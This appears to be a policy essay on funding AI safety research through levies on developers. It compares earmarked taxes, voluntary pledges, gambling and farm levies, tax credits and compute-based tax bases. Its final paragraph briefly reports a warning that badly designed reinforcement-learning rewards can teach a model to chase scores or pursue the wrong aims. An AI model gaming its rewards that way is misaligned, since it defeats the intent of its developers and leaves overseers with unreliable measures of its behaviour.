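A government that budgets well moves money between purposes until the last pound spent on each does about the same amount of good. Earmarking prevents some of those moves. Glazer and Proost give the example of a government that has money to spare for rural roads but cannot afford to improve the railways. Earmarking can also leave the earmarked service short of money if its tax brings in too little.

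Turkey earmarked taxes freely in the 1980s. According to McCleary, its special funds grew from 8 per cent of central government revenue in 1983 to more than 20 per cent in 1987. No central authority supervised them, and one fund taxed agricultural exports while another subsidised them at the same rate. The funds raised little extra money overall, because levies on particular imports reduced the ordinary customs duties going to the central budget.

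Rigid funding can also change how people behave. In *New policies create a new politics*, an article on Australia's plans for emissions trading, Ergas argues that an agency with a guaranteed income has a monopoly over it and so can get away with being inefficient. Interest groups can concentrate on defending or raising one tax instead of competing for a share of general revenue. People may also start to treat the reserved money as free. Ergas's example is an official Australian climate review, which claimed that using the revenue from emissions permits would put no pressure on public finances, although the government could have spent that revenue on something else.

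The general fund is less flexible than this suggests. McCleary notes that debt payments and social insurance come first in most budgets, and that programmes tend to continue once they have started. Some countries guard against corruption with rules so strict that money arrives late, and an earmarked fund can bypass them. Steady funding can also make long projects cheaper by letting them finish on time. Ergas nevertheless reads the empirical studies as finding that, on the whole, earmarking does more harm than good. In several European countries, for example, governments reserved the income from road charges for public transport and spent much of it on projects with very low returns.

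Another objection is that revenue, rather than need, determines spending. A tax on alcohol that pays for schools will raise more in a year when people drink more, even if the schools don't need more teachers. Even a tax on the users of a service may raise the wrong amount. McCleary shows that the efficient price for a service exactly covers its cost only under restrictive conditions. If each extra user costs less to serve than the last, the efficient price leaves a permanent loss. If the service benefits people who do not use it, it should receive a subsidy. In such cases, a fund limited to its own revenue will provide the wrong amount of the service.

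Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan later raised a more basic worry in *The Power to Tax*, which treats government as a monopolist that collects as much as its taxes allow. In a foreword to Buchanan's 1967 book, Brennan contrasts this with the earlier approach, in which voters choose how much of each service they want and judge the price by their taxes. The later work focuses instead on the most a tax could ever raise. Such a government would treat a new levy with a popular purpose mainly as a new source of revenue. An earmark would restrain it only if the money had to add to what the government already spent on that purpose, which is hard to enforce.

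### Which of these arguments fits AI safety

Buchanan's argument is strongest when the same people pay the tax, receive the service and decide how much of it to have. Ergas gives three conditions for an earmarked tax to inform public decisions in this way. The tax must be a payment for the benefit, it must determine spending at the margin, and taxpayers must be able to see how the government uses the money.

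Colombia's "valorization" tax comes close to meeting them. As McCleary describes it, a city picks a project such as a new street and marks out the area that will benefit. It estimates how much land values there will rise and divides the bill among the landowners, based partly on the size of each plot and its distance from the project. Even then, the city has trouble collecting if many of the people who benefit live outside the area, since those inside object to paying for them.

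A levy on AI developers would fail the first condition badly, since they would not be the main beneficiaries of the research. If developers pay for service A, the voter in the example faces a price of zero, apart from anything the developers pass on to customers, and asks for 10 units instead of 8. If developers decided instead, they would choose too little, because they would want only the research that repaid them. There is therefore no reason to expect a vote on such a levy to show how much safety research is worth having.

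Taxpayers would also struggle to monitor the spending. Dhillon and Perroni (2000), in *Tax Earmarking and Grass-roots Accountability*, show that earmarking can give people a greater stake in checking a public service, because it links what they find more directly to the tax they pay. But they assume that consumers can check the service themselves, as passengers can when they see whether the buses run. Chatbot users cannot see whether research has made a disaster less likely.

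Pigou's argument for making polluters pay fits better, but it explains only why developers should pay, not why the money should go to safety research. Some people will feel that money raised because of a danger should go towards reducing it. That feeling may help win votes for the tax, but it is no reason to think the tax will raise the right amount.

That leaves the commitment argument as the main reason to reserve the money. Safety research seems like spending that a later government would be tempted to cut, because its benefits arrive late and consist of accidents that never happen. By Brett and Keen's reasoning, supporters of safety work should want an earmark most when they have the votes to pass one now but expect to lose them soon.

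Rigidity is also an unusually serious problem for an AI levy, because the research that seems most useful when the levy passes may be out of date within a year or two. A law that reserved money for one method of testing models could keep funding that method long after a better one had replaced it. A broad purpose such as "AI safety" would avoid this, but a hostile government could reinterpret it more easily.

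One compromise is to give the earmark an end date. The World Bank reached a similar position on road funds in the 1980s. McCleary reports that the Bank's experience with these funds had been disappointing almost without exception. The Bank conceded that earmarking might still be better than the alternative in a badly managed public sector, provided it was temporary and there was a capable agency with carefully chosen priorities and controls against diversion. For AI safety, a fixed term of perhaps five years would protect research projects from the annual budget without guaranteeing them permanent funding. It would offer little protection if a hostile majority was in office when the term ended.

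### Why the right tax rate and the right budget can differ

A compute levy could aim both to discourage training that creates more risk than it is worth and to pay for research. The ideal rate for discouraging such training depends on the harm that each extra unit of compute does to other people. The ideal research budget depends on how much good the research can do, and a legislature should expand it until another dollar prevents only about a dollar's worth of harm. The revenue from the ideal rate need not equal the ideal budget.

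Suppose developers would use 100 million units of compute without a tax and 10 million fewer for each dollar of tax per unit. If the tax always equals the harm, the revenue is as follows.

| Harm and tax per unit | Compute used (million units) | Revenue ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 90 | 90 |
| $3 | 70 | 210 |
| $6 | 40 | 240 |
| $9 | 10 | 90 |

A tax equal to the harm raises the same revenue when each unit of training does $9 of harm as when it does $1, because the higher tax deters most of the training. If safety research worth funding would cost $120 million a year, a strong earmark would leave the fund with $90 million too much when the harm is $3 per unit, and $30 million too little when it is $1 or $9. A legislature could instead start from the budget and choose a tax of about $1.40, which would raise the $120 million. But if the harm was $3, that tax would cover less than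 half of the harm. A government of the kind Brennan and Buchanan feared would charge $5 whatever the harm was, because that rate raises the most money.

The research itself can increase the conflict between the two aims. Ergas objected to an Australian plan to link funding for low-emission technology to the sale of emissions permits. The more likely such research is to succeed, the lower the present price of emissions should be, and so the less revenue the permits should raise. But promising research deserves more money, as Ergas spelled out in an earlier version of the paper. The same reasoning applies to AI. If researchers were close to making powerful models much safer, the expected harm from future training would fall, and so would the ideal tax, just when the research most deserved support.

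Wasteful spending of earmarked revenue can also cancel the benefit of the tax. Ergas points out that the revenue from a corrective tax is usually large relative to the gain from the behaviour it changes. In the example, a $3 tax raises $210 million. It also stops 30 million units of training that were worth less than the harm they did, for a gain of ½ × $3 × 30 million, or $45 million. If the fund spent just over a fifth of its income on things of no value, it would cancel the entire gain. Even a well-justified large levy on AI would therefore need good projects to fund.

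Those projects might be hard to find quickly. Ergas argues that the supply of scientists grows slowly, so extra money for one kind of research may mostly raise their pay or draw them away from other work. Studies of research projects that the US Congress singled out for funding found that the money produced more publications, but that other researchers cited them relatively little. Ergas admits that most of these studies looked at grants reserved for particular projects, not money from an earmarked tax. The staffing problem could be worse in AI safety, because the fund would compete for staff with the companies that paid the levy.

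In practice, governments do not seem to base pollution taxes on the harm pollution causes. Glachant (2002) notes in *The political economy of emission tax design in environmental policy* that most of these taxes are earmarked and that their rates are generally too low to change polluters' behaviour much. Governments usually combine them with regulation. An AI levy designed to fund an office or a research programme would probably also be too low to change developers' behaviour much. It could still be a sensible way to raise money, as long as nobody relied on it to make developers more cautious.

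The economist Jan Tinbergen advised using a separate policy for each aim. A legislature could set the levy according to the harm, pay the revenue into the general fund, and decide the research budget on its merits. If it still wanted to commit money to research, it could reserve a fixed sum from the revenue and send the rest to the general fund. That would stop a boom in AI from automatically increasing the research budget, though the budget would still fall short if the levy raised less than the fixed sum.

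A government could instead decide on the work first and then charge developers whatever it costs, as New York will do for its oversight office. McCleary thinks many local charges arise this way, with officials proposing a service and then working out how to pay for it, and that this order greatly reduces the danger of raising the wrong amount. But each new decision about the amount makes the funding less certain, because it gives officials and voters another chance to favor other priorities.

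## Choosing between voluntary payments and a compulsory levy

A legislature does not need a levy if AI developers will pay for shared safety research voluntarily. Developers benefit from this research, and several have funded it. But each also benefits from research the others fund, which weakens its own reason to contribute.

### Why firms underfund research they share

Suppose five firms develop AI, and every dollar of shared safety research is worth 40 cents to each of them. All five can use the results, whoever paid. Each dollar therefore yields $2 for the industry, twice its cost, but the firm that pays gets only 40 cents back. If a firm gives g and the five together give G, the firm's net gain is

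0.4G − g

Each extra dollar a firm gives costs it $1 and brings it 40 cents, whatever the other four do, so each firm does best by giving nothing. The table shows the results when some firms pay $10 million each and the rest pay nothing.

| Firms that pay | Net gain of each payer ($ million) | Net gain of each non-payer ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
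| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five firms pay, each gains $10 million. A firm that then stops paying gains $16 million instead and costs each of the others $4 million. More generally, if there are n firms and each gains v dollars from a dollar of research, the free-riding problem arises when v is less than 1 but nv is more than 1.

Some cooperation is still possible, because three firms can profit from an agreement among themselves even if the other two pay nothing. Each of the three gains $2 million, so each has a reason to stay if it believes the agreement will collapse when anyone leaves. But every firm would rather be an outsider and gain $12 million, so it may be hard to find three volunteers.

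Free-riding also depends on the size of the firms. If three of them merged, the new company would gain $1.20 from each dollar of research and would pay for it alone. Romer (1993), in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, describes how American telephone companies used to pay a few per cent of their revenue to support Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. Free-riding was not a problem, because AT&T controlled the vast majority of those companies.

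The public also gains from safety research, and firms have no reason to count that gain. Suppose that the first dollar is worth $2 to the five firms together and another $2 to everyone else, and that both values fall steadily to zero as spending reaches $100 million. If the firms acted as a cartel, they would keep spending until the next dollar was worth only $1 to them. With R as total spending in millions of dollars, they would stop where

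2(1 − R/100) = 1, so R = 50

Counting the public's gain as well, spending should continue until

4(1 − R/100) = 1, so R = 75

The firms would spend nothing if they acted separately. Forming a cartel would eliminate free-riding among them, but the cartel would still spend a third less than it should.

### Why a firm may pay anyway

AI developers do spend money on safety research, partly because a firm that does the research itself gets more from it than its rivals do. It sees the results first, fits them to its own models and keeps the staff who understand them. If those advantages add 70 cents per dollar spent, the firm gets back $1.10 in total and the research pays for itself. But the firm will choose projects for their private value, and it may keep the results secret.

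Companies may also pay voluntarily to improve their reputation with customers, employees and politicians. But these groups mostly see the sum a company announces and can't easily check what happened to the money. Tupikova (2026), in *EGBA Cuts Members' Reported Harm Funding by More Than Half*, reports an example from gambling. In July 2025 the European Gaming and Betting Association said that its members had spent €148.9 million on research, education and treatment in 2024. Sixteen months later it cut the figure to €64.8 million, so in the meantime its members had received credit for more than twice what they now report.

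A firm may also pay hoping to avoid a compulsory charge, or to improve its relations with the officials who would design one. This seems to have mattered in Britain.

### How Britain replaced voluntary payments for gambling harm

For years, British gambling operators had to contribute to research, harm prevention or treatment as a condition of their licences, but the regulator, the Gambling Commission, had no power to set the amount. The UK *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) gives this as the reason payments varied so widely. Some operators met the condition by paying "as little as £1 a year", according to a government statement in Harris Hagan's *Initial Consultation Response on Statutory Levy*.

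The target for voluntary donations from gambling operators was £10 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of gross gambling yield (roughly what operators keep after paying out winnings). In 2018/19 GambleAware, the charity that received most of the money, raised £9.6 million. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling's *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy* reports that 64 per cent of operators contributed that year. In 2019/20 ten companies gave 63 per cent of GambleAware's donations, and the median donation was £250. The board saw this as evidence of free-riding.

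Donations then grew quickly. In 2020 the four largest operators promised to raise their contributions from 0.25 per cent of yield to 1 per cent over four years. In 2023/24, the last year of the promise, GambleAware received £49.5 million, of which those four gave £46.6 million, or 94 per cent. The voluntary system eventually raised a lot of money, but it depended on four companies, and the charity did not know what it would receive the following year.

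It is hard to say how voluntary the increase was, because the Gambling Act had allowed ministers to impose a levy since 2005, and by the end of 2020 they were reviewing the Act and asking for evidence on levies. The operators could also change their minds about where the money went. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling recounts that the industry had promised £100 million to the Chadlington Committee. In June 2020 the industry said the money would go to GambleAware instead, and some weeks later it said the committee would get £100,000.

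The statutory levy began in April 2025. The main rates apply to an operator's gross gambling yield in the previous year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*.

| Activity | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Most online gambling, and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and machine suppliers | 0.1% |

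Operators that would owe less than £10 pay nothing, and the National Lottery is exempt. Ministers set a higher rate for online operators because problem gambling is more common online and because land-based premises cost more to run. An online operator with a yield of £50 million owes £550,000, and a chain of betting shops with the same yield owes £250,000.

The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90 million to £100 million ministers had expected. Half goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. The National Health Service commissions the treatment in England. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, whose gambling programme has an average budget of £20 million a year from 2025 to 2030.

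The levy raised about 45 per cent more than the £83 million that GambleAware received in 2023/24 from donations (£49.5 million) and the Gambling Commission's regulatory settlements with operators (£33.5 million). Comparing the levy with donations alone makes the increase look much larger. The largest operators were already giving about 1 per cent of their yield, so the new rates probably changed their bills much less than those of an online firm that used to give £250.

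Collecting the levy money proved easier than spending it. GambleAware, which had campaigned for a levy, closed on 31 March 2026 (SBC News, 2026). Its chief executive complained to MPs that funding decisions were late and that nobody was leading the new system, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026). The charity distributed £8.3 million in 2025/26 to keep the system stable, the same source adds. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport had to offer three more months of grants, under its *Gambling Levy Transition Fund*, to services that had relied on voluntary money and had won none from the levy. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that officials refused some independent charities while approving older ones with reserves built up from industry donations.

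The government expects to formally review the levy for the first time by 2030. Until then there will be little evidence on whether it reduces harm. Experience so far shows that a compulsory levy can spread the cost of research and treatment across an industry. It also shows that a government should decide who will spend the money before it shuts down the old system.

### Letting the payers vote

A compulsory levy can still have the payers' consent. In the game, no firm will give a dollar by itself, but every firm should vote for a rule that makes all five give one, because each would pay $1 and gain $2. A firm that votes against the rule presumably thinks that the research is worth less than it costs, or that its rivals will get most of the benefit. It is not trying to free-ride, since it can escape payment only if everyone else does too.

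The Australian Academy of Science modelled its proposed AI levy on the levies that Australian farmers pay. Producers usually vote on a levy, then request it through their industry body. The federal government collects the money and passes it to a research corporation. It also matches the corporation's research spending, generally up to 0.5 per cent of the value of the industry's output. Wool growers vote regularly on their rate, and in 2018 they cut it from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

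Matching deals with the public's share of the benefit. In the example, the five firms would vote for $50 million of research if they had to pay for all of it. If the government added a dollar for each of theirs, they would pay only half of the cost and would go on until

2(1 − R/100) = 0.5, so R = 75

That is the amount worth spending once we count the public's gain. The result is exact only because, in this example, the public gains as much as the firms. If the public gained nine times as much, which seems at least as likely for research on catastrophic risks, taxpayers would have to pay nine-tenths of the cost for the vote to produce the right amount.

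British growers have shown that payers can also end a levy by voting against it. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB) charged growers a compulsory levy to pay for research and other services. Its horticulture levy raised about £7 million a year, and the AHDB held £5 million in reserves, according to The Press and Journal. Three Lincolnshire growers triggered a ballot on the horticulture levy, and the potato industry soon held one too. Each payer had one vote, but the organisers also calculated the results by the value of levy paid.

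| 2021 ballot | Turnout | Votes to end the levy | Votes to end it, by value of levy paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horticulture | 69% | 61% | 43% |
| Potatoes | 64% | 66.4% | 63.2% |

In horticulture, the growers who paid most of the money wanted to keep the levy, but a larger number who paid less wanted to end it. The potato vote was clearly for ending the levy, whether measured by the number of voters or by how much they paid. Opposition was especially strong among potato buyers, who paid a separate levy, with 82.1 per cent voting to end it. The horticulture figures come from Nicolson's *UK horticulture growers vote to abolish levy for AHDB* and South West Farmer, and the potato figures from FarmingUK and Fruitnet.

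Leaders in both industries blamed poor value for the votes against the levies. Ali Capper of the National Farmers' Union said many horticultural growers felt disappointed or disengaged with how the AHDB spent their levy, and the AHDB's own chairman said most of the potato industry felt it was getting too little. Ministers respected the ballots and abolished both levies in 2022. The minister told Parliament that growers of soft fruit, tree fruit and mushrooms had voted to keep a levy (Hansard, 2022). Because a single ballot decided the levy for all of horticulture, these growers lost research they were willing to fund.

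These ballots did test consent, but they measured what the research was worth to growers, which is reasonable for a service meant mainly for them. A ballot of AI developers would be a poorer guide because much of the benefit would go to people who don't vote, which is also why a cartel would spend too little. The voting rule would also matter more with so few payers. A vote by headcount could let two or three small developers defeat the largest, while a vote by revenue or compute could give one company a veto.

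### Romer's competing boards

Romer wanted to extend voted levies to any industry and to make the recipients compete for the money. Companies would first ask the US Secretary of Commerce to certify that their industry had a common need, such as university research, and then vote on a tax of, say, 1 per cent of sales. If a large enough share of the industry approved, every firm would have to pay.

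Each firm would choose which of several investment boards received its money. The boards would operate as private nonprofit foundations. A company with $200 million in sales would owe $2 million and might give half to a board for university research and half to one that developed better equipment. Any firm that disliked the existing boards could start another. If none was worth the cost, the industry could repeal the tax in a later vote.

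Romer added several safeguards. The boards could pay only for work open to the whole industry on equal terms, and they could not fund research inside the companies that paid the tax. They would have to make all their activities public and could not spend the money on lobbying. The law would cap the tax at around 2 per cent of sales. The tax would apply to imports but not exports, so a firm could not escape it by moving its factory abroad.

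The closest precedent Romer found was a 1937 American law that lets growers vote for "marketing orders", many of which collect money for research and promotion. An order typically needs support from two-thirds of the growers, or from growers who produce two-thirds of the output. Neither British levy would have met that standard. But each marketing order sends all its money to a single board, and Romer thought boards would stay more useful if they had to compete. Some observers believed that the research institute serving American electricity companies had become less effective because it had no competitors.

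Romer's plan stops firms from free-riding on one another's payments, and it might have saved some of the AHDB's work, since mushroom growers could have supported their own board. But the boards would compete to please the firms. Suppose one board's research is worth 40 cents per dollar spent to each of five developers and nothing to the public, while another board's is worth 20 cents to each developer and $4 to the public. The first produces $2 of benefit per dollar and the second $5, yet every developer would choose the first. For AI safety, a legislature would at least have to reserve part of the money for work that mainly benefits people who have no vote.

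### What AI developers have given so far

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had recently set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, announced a fund for independent safety research. Several philanthropists also donated. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) puts the initial total at more than $10 million and says the fund expected further contributions. Three years later, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still lists the fund at "$10 million+". The fund has made two rounds of grants and is keeping the rest of its money for narrow projects. In the second round it gave just over $5 million to 11 groups out of more than 100 applicants, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

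The same companies give far more when they have more to gain. In October 2026, 11 technology firms pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and software to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Credits cost a company less than their list price and introduce scientists to its products, so they should not be treated as equal to cash grants, but the difference in giving is still very large.

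The Alignment Project, a British government fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, has attracted somewhat more money. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives its total as £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The company said it would have no influence on which projects the fund chose. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* also quotes its argument that outside researchers can pursue ideas that may not suit any one organisation's plans. That is a fair explanation of why a company left to itself would underfund such ideas.

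OpenAI made its best-known promise in July 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem, to be used over four years. The company disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to that amount and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. The New Yorker later put the share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI has said that the promise always covered safety work across the company and that it continues to uphold it.

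The dispute is hard to settle because the promise was so vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 5 per cent a year or most of the computing power in the final year. Even the base was ambiguous in practice, since 20 per cent of the computing power a company has today can soon be a tiny share of its total. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, an even 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been only about 0.6 per cent of the total by the start of the fourth year. A levy law would have to define its base and payment dates, and a regulator could enforce them.

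Other voluntary promises have weakened. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July that the largest had diluted key commitments as their models became more powerful. In September, six companies signed a White House accord with new voluntary commitments on safety practices. Judging by *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), none of these was a promise to fund research.

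In October, Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund for the public good. This fund could be much larger than the AI Safety Fund, but Anthropic has not reserved any of it for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* lists possible uses that include donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help with AI's effects on jobs.

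Critics have responded by asking for fixed shares. In April 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News that companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety. A pseudonymous writer, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to commit a quarter once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The quarter is based on the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that often goes on safety, but this comparison does not show how much useful research the money would buy.

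### Tax credits for safety research

A government could make shared research cheaper for firms instead of making them pay for it. With a tax credit at rate s, a firm that spends a dollar on research bears only 1 − s of the cost. In the original game, where a dollar of research is always worth 40 cents to each firm, nobody pays until

1 − s < 0.4, so s > 0.6

A 20 per cent credit would therefore not persuade firms to fund research that benefits them only as readers. It might persuade a firm that was already close to funding the work for its own reasons, but it would also reward every firm that would have done the work anyway.

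If the value of research falls as spending rises, the credit has to be even larger. When total spending reaches $75 million in the earlier example, another dollar is worth only 10 cents to each firm, so a credit would have to cover 90 per cent of the cost to get spending that high. Taxpayers would pay $67.5 million and developers $7.5 million. One developer might pay all $7.5 million while the other four read the results for free. A credit therefore doesn't stop free-riding among developers, and it makes the problem less visible because the public pays most of the cost.

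An income tax credit for safety research may be acceptable to someone who thinks the public should pay because it gains most, but it fits poorly with the idea that those who create a risk should bear its cost. The credit is also worth nothing to a developer that owes no income tax, unless the government pays it in cash. Developers would also have an incentive to describe ordinary product work as safety research.

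With a levy, by contrast, each of the five firms would pay $15 million of the $75 million and gain research worth about $18.8 million to it. All five would be better off than with no research, although they would have preferred the smaller levy of $50 million. No firm could free-ride on the others' payments, but a developer outside the taxing country still could, and so could a legislature that withdrew its own research money once the levy began.

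### A duty to spend in-house

The other alternative is to require each developer to spend a set amount on its own safety work. The government then doesn't have to run a fund, and the work is done by people with access to the most advanced models. Every covered firm has to contribute, but firms can still free-ride by choosing work that is useful only to them.

Suppose a developer must spend $10 million. It could do shared research worth 40 cents per dollar to each of the industry's five firms, including itself, or test its own products, which is worth 90 cents per dollar to itself and nothing to anyone else. It would choose the testing, because it would gain $9 million from that and only $4 million from the shared research. Yet the shared research would be worth $20 million to the industry as a whole. A law may have good reason to require product testing, but that testing doesn't supply research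 for everyone.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, contains the most developed version of such a duty. Developers would have to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, starting at perhaps 5 per cent and rising to 25 per cent if the early results were good. They could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to nonprofit safety groups. The percentages are part of a wider plan to slow the development of more capable models, so they are not estimates of how much research is worth doing.

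Deciding what counts as safety research is hard because much AI research makes models both safer and more capable, and a company knows far more about its own projects than an inspector does. The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the results and nearly all of the code. A company that used the computing power set aside for safety research to improve its products would then bear the full cost but share the benefit with all of its competitors. This free-rider problem would leave companies little reason to disguise product research as safety research.

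Companies have little reason to do published safety research well. A developer could meet its quota with dull experiments and wait for someone else to make the discoveries. It may also resist publishing the most relevant experiments, because they may involve the code it most wants to keep secret. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions to the publication rule, but this brings back some of the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid.

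A levy that pays for independent research avoids the problem of developers spending time without making progress, because researchers who do poor work can lose their grants to others. Its weakness is that outside researchers have limited access to the models and to the computing power needed to study them. A legislature could reduce that weakness by letting developers pay part of the levy in computing time for these researchers, but someone would then have to decide how to value that time. The White House did not explain how it valued the $2.4 billion of Genesis pledges, and a developer paying its tax in computing credits would prefer to count them at full price.

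## Choosing what to tax and at what rate

A legislature that makes the levy compulsory must choose what to charge it on, known as the tax base. It could tax the operations used to train a model, the chips that perform them, the tokens a model produces or the developer's revenue. It could also fix a budget first and divide it pro rata among developers. Ideally the base would be easy to measure and hard to avoid, bring in steady income, and make developers pay more if they create more risk. These aims conflict, since training operations seem to match the risk most closely but may be the least reliable source of money.

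### A 1 per cent levy on a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run takes

3 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 208 million chip-hours. With 87,000 chips it would last 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour the computing costs $417 million, so a 1 per cent levy raises $4.2 million.

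Raising $100 million a year, the sum proposed for the federal testing centre CAISI, would take 24 such runs each year. If developers carried out only five a year that the government could tax, the rate would have to be 4.8 per cent to raise the same amount.

A percentage levy also needs a price to apply to. A developer that owns its chips pays no hourly rent, so the tax authority would have to estimate a rent. The government could instead charge a flat amount per operation, which in this example would be about $1.4 million for every 10^26 operations. If new chips halve the cost of an operation, the percentage levy raises half as much from the same run, while the flat charge raises the same amount.

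A flat charge needs a reliable count of what is taxed, but AI companies usually keep their counts secret, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. In a December 2026 thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov reconsidered a guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for some Claude models after Anthropic released new information, and worked through what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that.

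Even the unit is ambiguous, because chips perform more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers. According to Nesov, switching from a common 16-bit format to an 8-bit one usually doubled the speed on older chips and multiplies it by 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A law that didn't specify how to count the two formats could produce very different tax bills for the same number of chip-hours.

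### When the same model needs less computing

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training operations F as follows:

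C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models, because the models within each family differed in size but shared the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

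exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

After a year at this rate, a developer could match the example model with 5 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $69 million. If the levy applied only above 10^26 operations, the developer would owe nothing. The compute needed to match the model would fall below that threshold after a little over seven months.

Ho and colleagues stress that the figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no reduction to a 50-fold one. But any factor above three would take this run below the threshold within a year, and a slower rate would only delay it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an older finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, which would exempt the run after two years.

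Better methods need not reduce the levy's revenue, because developers may use the savings to train better models. A company that spends $417 million on a run every year still owes $4.2 million a year. But competitors that reach the old level of capability a year later pay nothing, although their models may be as dangerous as the taxed one.

How much the levy raises therefore depends on how large developers choose to make their runs, and many are smaller than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN notes that the figures include the later stages of training, and quotes Anthropic's comment that many models used "considerably less". Nesov points out that because the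 claim covers only "most" models, the largest may have used more. Even so, a levy on individual runs above 10^26 operations would have raised nothing from most of a leading developer's releases that year.

New York avoids part of this problem, because a developer that has crossed the threshold once stays covered even if its later models are smaller.

Another response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

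At the central rate from Ho and colleagues, a tenfold cut in the threshold would be offset in about 15 months. It would also add little revenue, because a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and a 1 per cent levy on it would raise $139,000. A law could lower the threshold automatically, but if it divided 10^26 by six each year, the levy would cover runs costing about $4 million after two years. It would then reach many small developers unless it exempted companies with low revenue.

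### How developers could stay below the threshold

Taxpayers often crowd just below a threshold, which economists call bunching. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of exactly that size costs $139 million. If exceeding the threshold makes the whole run taxable, one more operation adds $1.4 million in tax. A developer that had planned to exceed it by 1 per cent could trim the run to avoid the tax, and would save about as much again in computing.

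Taxing only the operations above the threshold removes the jump. A developer would then owe $2.8 million instead of $4.2 million on a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and almost nothing on a run just over the threshold. But if the same threshold also triggers safety duties, developers will still have a reason to stay below it, and these duties could easily cost more than the levy.

Developers could also divide the training into stages. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both make some of their models by continuing to train earlier ones. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and later trains it with another 4 × 10^25. Each stage falls below the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds it. New York's law counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Any levy on training would need a similar rule, and its drafters would also have to decide what to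 count when a developer uses one model's output to train another.

The levy should count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can add a great deal of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on figures OpenAI published in November 2026, concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason before they answer.

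Kaplan's article, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, makes a similar comparison between two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 after pretraining, but scored 137 on a broad index of capability, against 149 for o3. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. A levy on pretraining alone would encourage the same shift, though only weakly at 1 per cent.

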